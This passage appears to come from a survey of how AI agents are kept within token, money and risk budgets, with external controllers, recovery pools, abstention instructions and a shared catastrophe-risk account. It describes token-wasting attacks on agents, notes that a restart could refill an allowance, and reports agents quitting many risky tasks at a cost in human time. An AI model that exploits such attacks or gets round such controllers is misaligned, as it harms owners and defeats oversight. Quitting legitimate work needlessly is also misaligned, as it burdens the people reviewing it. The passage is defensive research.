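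The models also detected failure late. On tasks that were going to fail, they still rated them feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most of the warnings came in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

Even these late warnings would be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping at the first "impossible" would save 28–64% of the tokens used on failed tasks, while lowering the success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points. Suppose an agent spends 10,000 tokens on each of 1,000 tasks and completes 600 of them. If stopping early saves half the tokens on the 400 failures but also ends 30 tasks that would have succeeded, it saves about 67,000 tokens for each lost success. The agent normally uses about 17,000 tokens per success, so that is enough to complete about four other tasks. Stopping early is worthwhile if the tasks are interchangeable,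 but not if one of the abandoned tasks was essential.

Training raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether a box-pushing task was still feasible from 26% to about 90%. But even after further training, its estimated ranges contained the true cost only 47% of the time. The skill also transferred poorly to other kinds of task.

If an agent's estimates are consistently biased, a designer can correct them outside the agent by multiplying them by a factor. For example, if past tasks show that the agent's upper estimates need to be 1.8 times as large to cover 90% of cases, an upper estimate of 20,000 more tokens becomes 36,000. The factor has to come from similar tasks and needs updating when the model changes.

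### What happens without a firm limit

Some agents have no effective limit on spending. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed budget overruns in 21 agent software projects from 2023 to 2026, quoting a public report for each. An agent that keeps retrying a failed step may spend only a few cents each time, but the total can reach thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The problem recurs in software from separate teams, but the catalogue can't be used to estimate how common it is, because Khan looked specifically for overruns.

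Eleven entries involve a problem that arises when several agents share a budget. Suppose the budget has $10 left, and two agents check it at the same moment. Both see $10 and each starts an $8 job, so together they spend $16. When Khan recreated this problem, the agents overspent in all 30 trials. They never overspent when the software let only one agent at a time check the balance and deduct from it.

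A firm limit also requires the software to set money aside before each call, without knowing the price. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost to be safe. A business that spends $500 a day on prepaid calls might have to commit $3,000. More accurate estimates reduce this amount, but some took one or two seconds per call. The method also can't guarantee a limit for models that bill for hidden reasoning, because the usual cap on a call's output doesn't cover the hidden tokens. For those models, Khan treats the method as a backup to the provider's own controls on reasoning.

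### Setting tokens aside for recovery

A spending limit can stop an agent just before it finishes, so some designs keep a separate allowance for recovery. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, start with a total limit of H tokens and put a fraction ρ into a recovery pool:

recovery pool = ρH, ordinary budget = (1 − ρ)H.

A controller outside the agent gives each part of the task a single grant from the ordinary budget, based on how much similar work has needed before. If the grant runs out or the agent gets stuck in a loop, the controller freezes that part of the task. It can then draw on the reserve pool for a limited number of recovery attempts. Restarting or renaming the task doesn't refill the pool, because otherwise an attacker could cause failures to make the agent use more resources.

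The researchers tested this against three attacks that try to waste an agent's tokens.

| Attack | Tasks finished without the pool | Tasks finished with it | Share of the pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk text that stays in the agent's context | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| Very large tool outputs | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| Repeated false errors | 31% | 55% | 32% |

These gains overstate how much the recovery pool helps, because the pool mostly repairs interruptions caused by the controller's own limits. An agent without the controller finished about as many tasks in most tests, and under the strongest junk-text attack it finished 57%, compared with 43% for the agent with the controller and pool. The benefit of the whole system is lower token use. It used 77% fewer tokens than the agent without the controller when tool outputs were largest, but only 5% fewer with the most false errors. The pool makes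 strict limits practical by preventing them from ending so many tasks.

The right size for a pool depends on how many tokens the task and any recovery are likely to need. Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens for each task. Ordinary work needs no more than 70,000 tokens in 85% of tasks, 80,000 in 10% and 90,000 in 5%. A fault occurs at the end of one task in five, and the agent then needs more tokens to recover and finish: 10,000 in half of these cases, 20,000 in 30% and 30,000 in 20%. The number of tokens needed for recovery doesn't depend on the number needed for ordinary work.

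| Recovery pool | Ordinary budget | Tasks whose ordinary work fits | Recoveries the pool covers | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| 20,000 | 80,000 | 95% | 80% | 91.2% |
| 30,000 | 70,000 | 85% | 100% | 85% |

The best of these pools is 20,000 tokens. In the first row, every fault uses up everything left in the ordinary budget, as an endless loop would. If faults never did that, the agent could recover using whatever tokens remained, and it would finish 99.1% of tasks without a separate pool because it could use every token wherever it was needed. In this example, a separate pool is worth having only if more than about two in five faults drain the budget.

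How an agent uses a limited number of recovery attempts also matters. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes a controller that identifies the type of failure before choosing a remedy. It may wait and retry after a timeout, repair a badly formed request or fetch new data when the old data are out of date. With only one recovery attempt, this approach completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 88.2% for making a new plan every time and 85.3% for simply retrying.

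The test used 100 artificial tasks with simulated tools, and the researchers had prepared remedies for the kinds of failure they introduced. Unfamiliar failures would probably narrow the gap. Still, diagnosis can substitute for a larger reserve. If it reduced every recovery in the example above to 10,000 tokens, a pool of that size would be enough to finish every task.

### When to stop or ask a person

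An agent that stops before a risky action can prevent harm without using many tokens, but someone may then have to decide what it should do next. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions, where a careless action could cause harm. In one task, the agent has to give a delivery worker access to a home but may not have enough information to tell which person the user means.

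Telling the agents they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40. Helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The results varied greatly between models.

| Model | Safety without the option to quit | Safety with strict instructions | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
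| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0% |

The instructions are easy to add and helped most of the models. They reduced helpfulness only slightly in the study, but the loss may be larger in everyday work. The tasks were deliberately risky, most of the models were not very helpful to begin with, and another language model did the scoring. The study doesn't show how often the same instructions would interrupt a safe task.

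How often an agent quits a task matters because each time may require a person's attention. GPT-5 was almost as safe as Claude Sonnet 4 but quit about a sixth as often. If a person spent five minutes on each task an agent quit, 1,000 tasks like those in the test would take about ten hours of that person's time with GPT-5 and 60 with Claude Sonnet 4.

When people have no spare time, asking them one question leaves another unanswered, and the value of that lost answer counts against asking. A reviewer may also need to keep some time free. Suppose the reviewer can answer ten questions a day and always has more than ten routine ones waiting, each worth 10. On one day in 20, an urgent question arrives, and leaving it unanswered loses 400. Keeping one slot free is worth 20 a day on average, more than a routine answer, so the reviewer should keep it free. A second urgent question arrives on only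 one day in 100, so a second free slot is worth 4, less than a routine answer.

The free slot loses value as the day goes on. If the urgent question is equally likely to arrive at any time, the slot is worth only 10 by midday. From then on, the reviewer should use it for a routine question.

### Dividing an allowance for catastrophic risk

An owner can also limit the total chance of a catastrophe and divide that limit among many actions or agents. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield does this across the steps of a single run. For several agents, a controller can keep one account:

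1. Choose the highest acceptable chance of a catastrophe over a period, ε.
2. Before each action, find an upper limit qᵢ on the chance that it will cause a catastrophe, given everything that has happened so far.
3. Allow the action only if at least qᵢ remains in the account, and deduct it.
4. Don't refill the account until the period ends.

The total deducted can never exceed ε, so

P(at least one catastrophe) ≤ E[Σ qᵢ] ≤ ε.

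The first step in this formula works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. This holds even if the failures aren't independent and the agents choose later actions in response to earlier results.

Suppose the owner accepts a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a year and divides it equally among ten agents. Each agent can then take 100 actions, each with a one-in-100,000 risk. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.995%, just under the 1% allowed. If the same cause makes several actions fail together, the chance of any catastrophe is lower, but the damage may be much greater. This limit covers only the probability of a catastrophe, so the owner would need a separate limit, such as one on CVaR, to control its size.

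Equal shares are simple but may waste reward. If one agent earns 50 from an action with a risk of one in 100,000 and another earns 5 from an equally risky action, the first should get more of the allowance. A shared account allows this, but agents might use it all on low-value actions early in the year. The controller can prevent that by setting a minimum reward for each unit of risk, which acts as a shadow price. It must also check the account and deduct from it in a single operation, or two agents could use the same allowance, as agents did with money in Khan's tests.

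The guarantee relies on some demanding assumptions:

- **The risk estimates are high enough.** Under the rule of three, it takes about 300,000 trials without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that an action's risk is below one in 100,000. Most estimates will have to rely partly on a model of the system, and if they are too low, the guarantee fails.
- **The controller sees every risky action.** An agent that can act without permission, or get a new allowance by restarting, is outside the guarantee.
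- **The estimates include combined effects.** Two agents might each make a harmless change that becomes dangerous when both are in place. The second change then has to carry the extra risk, so the controller needs to know about the first.
- **Stopping is safe.** An agent that uses up its allowance halfway through a task may be in a situation where doing nothing is also dangerous. The controller should approve a risky action only if enough will remain for the agent to stop safely afterwards.
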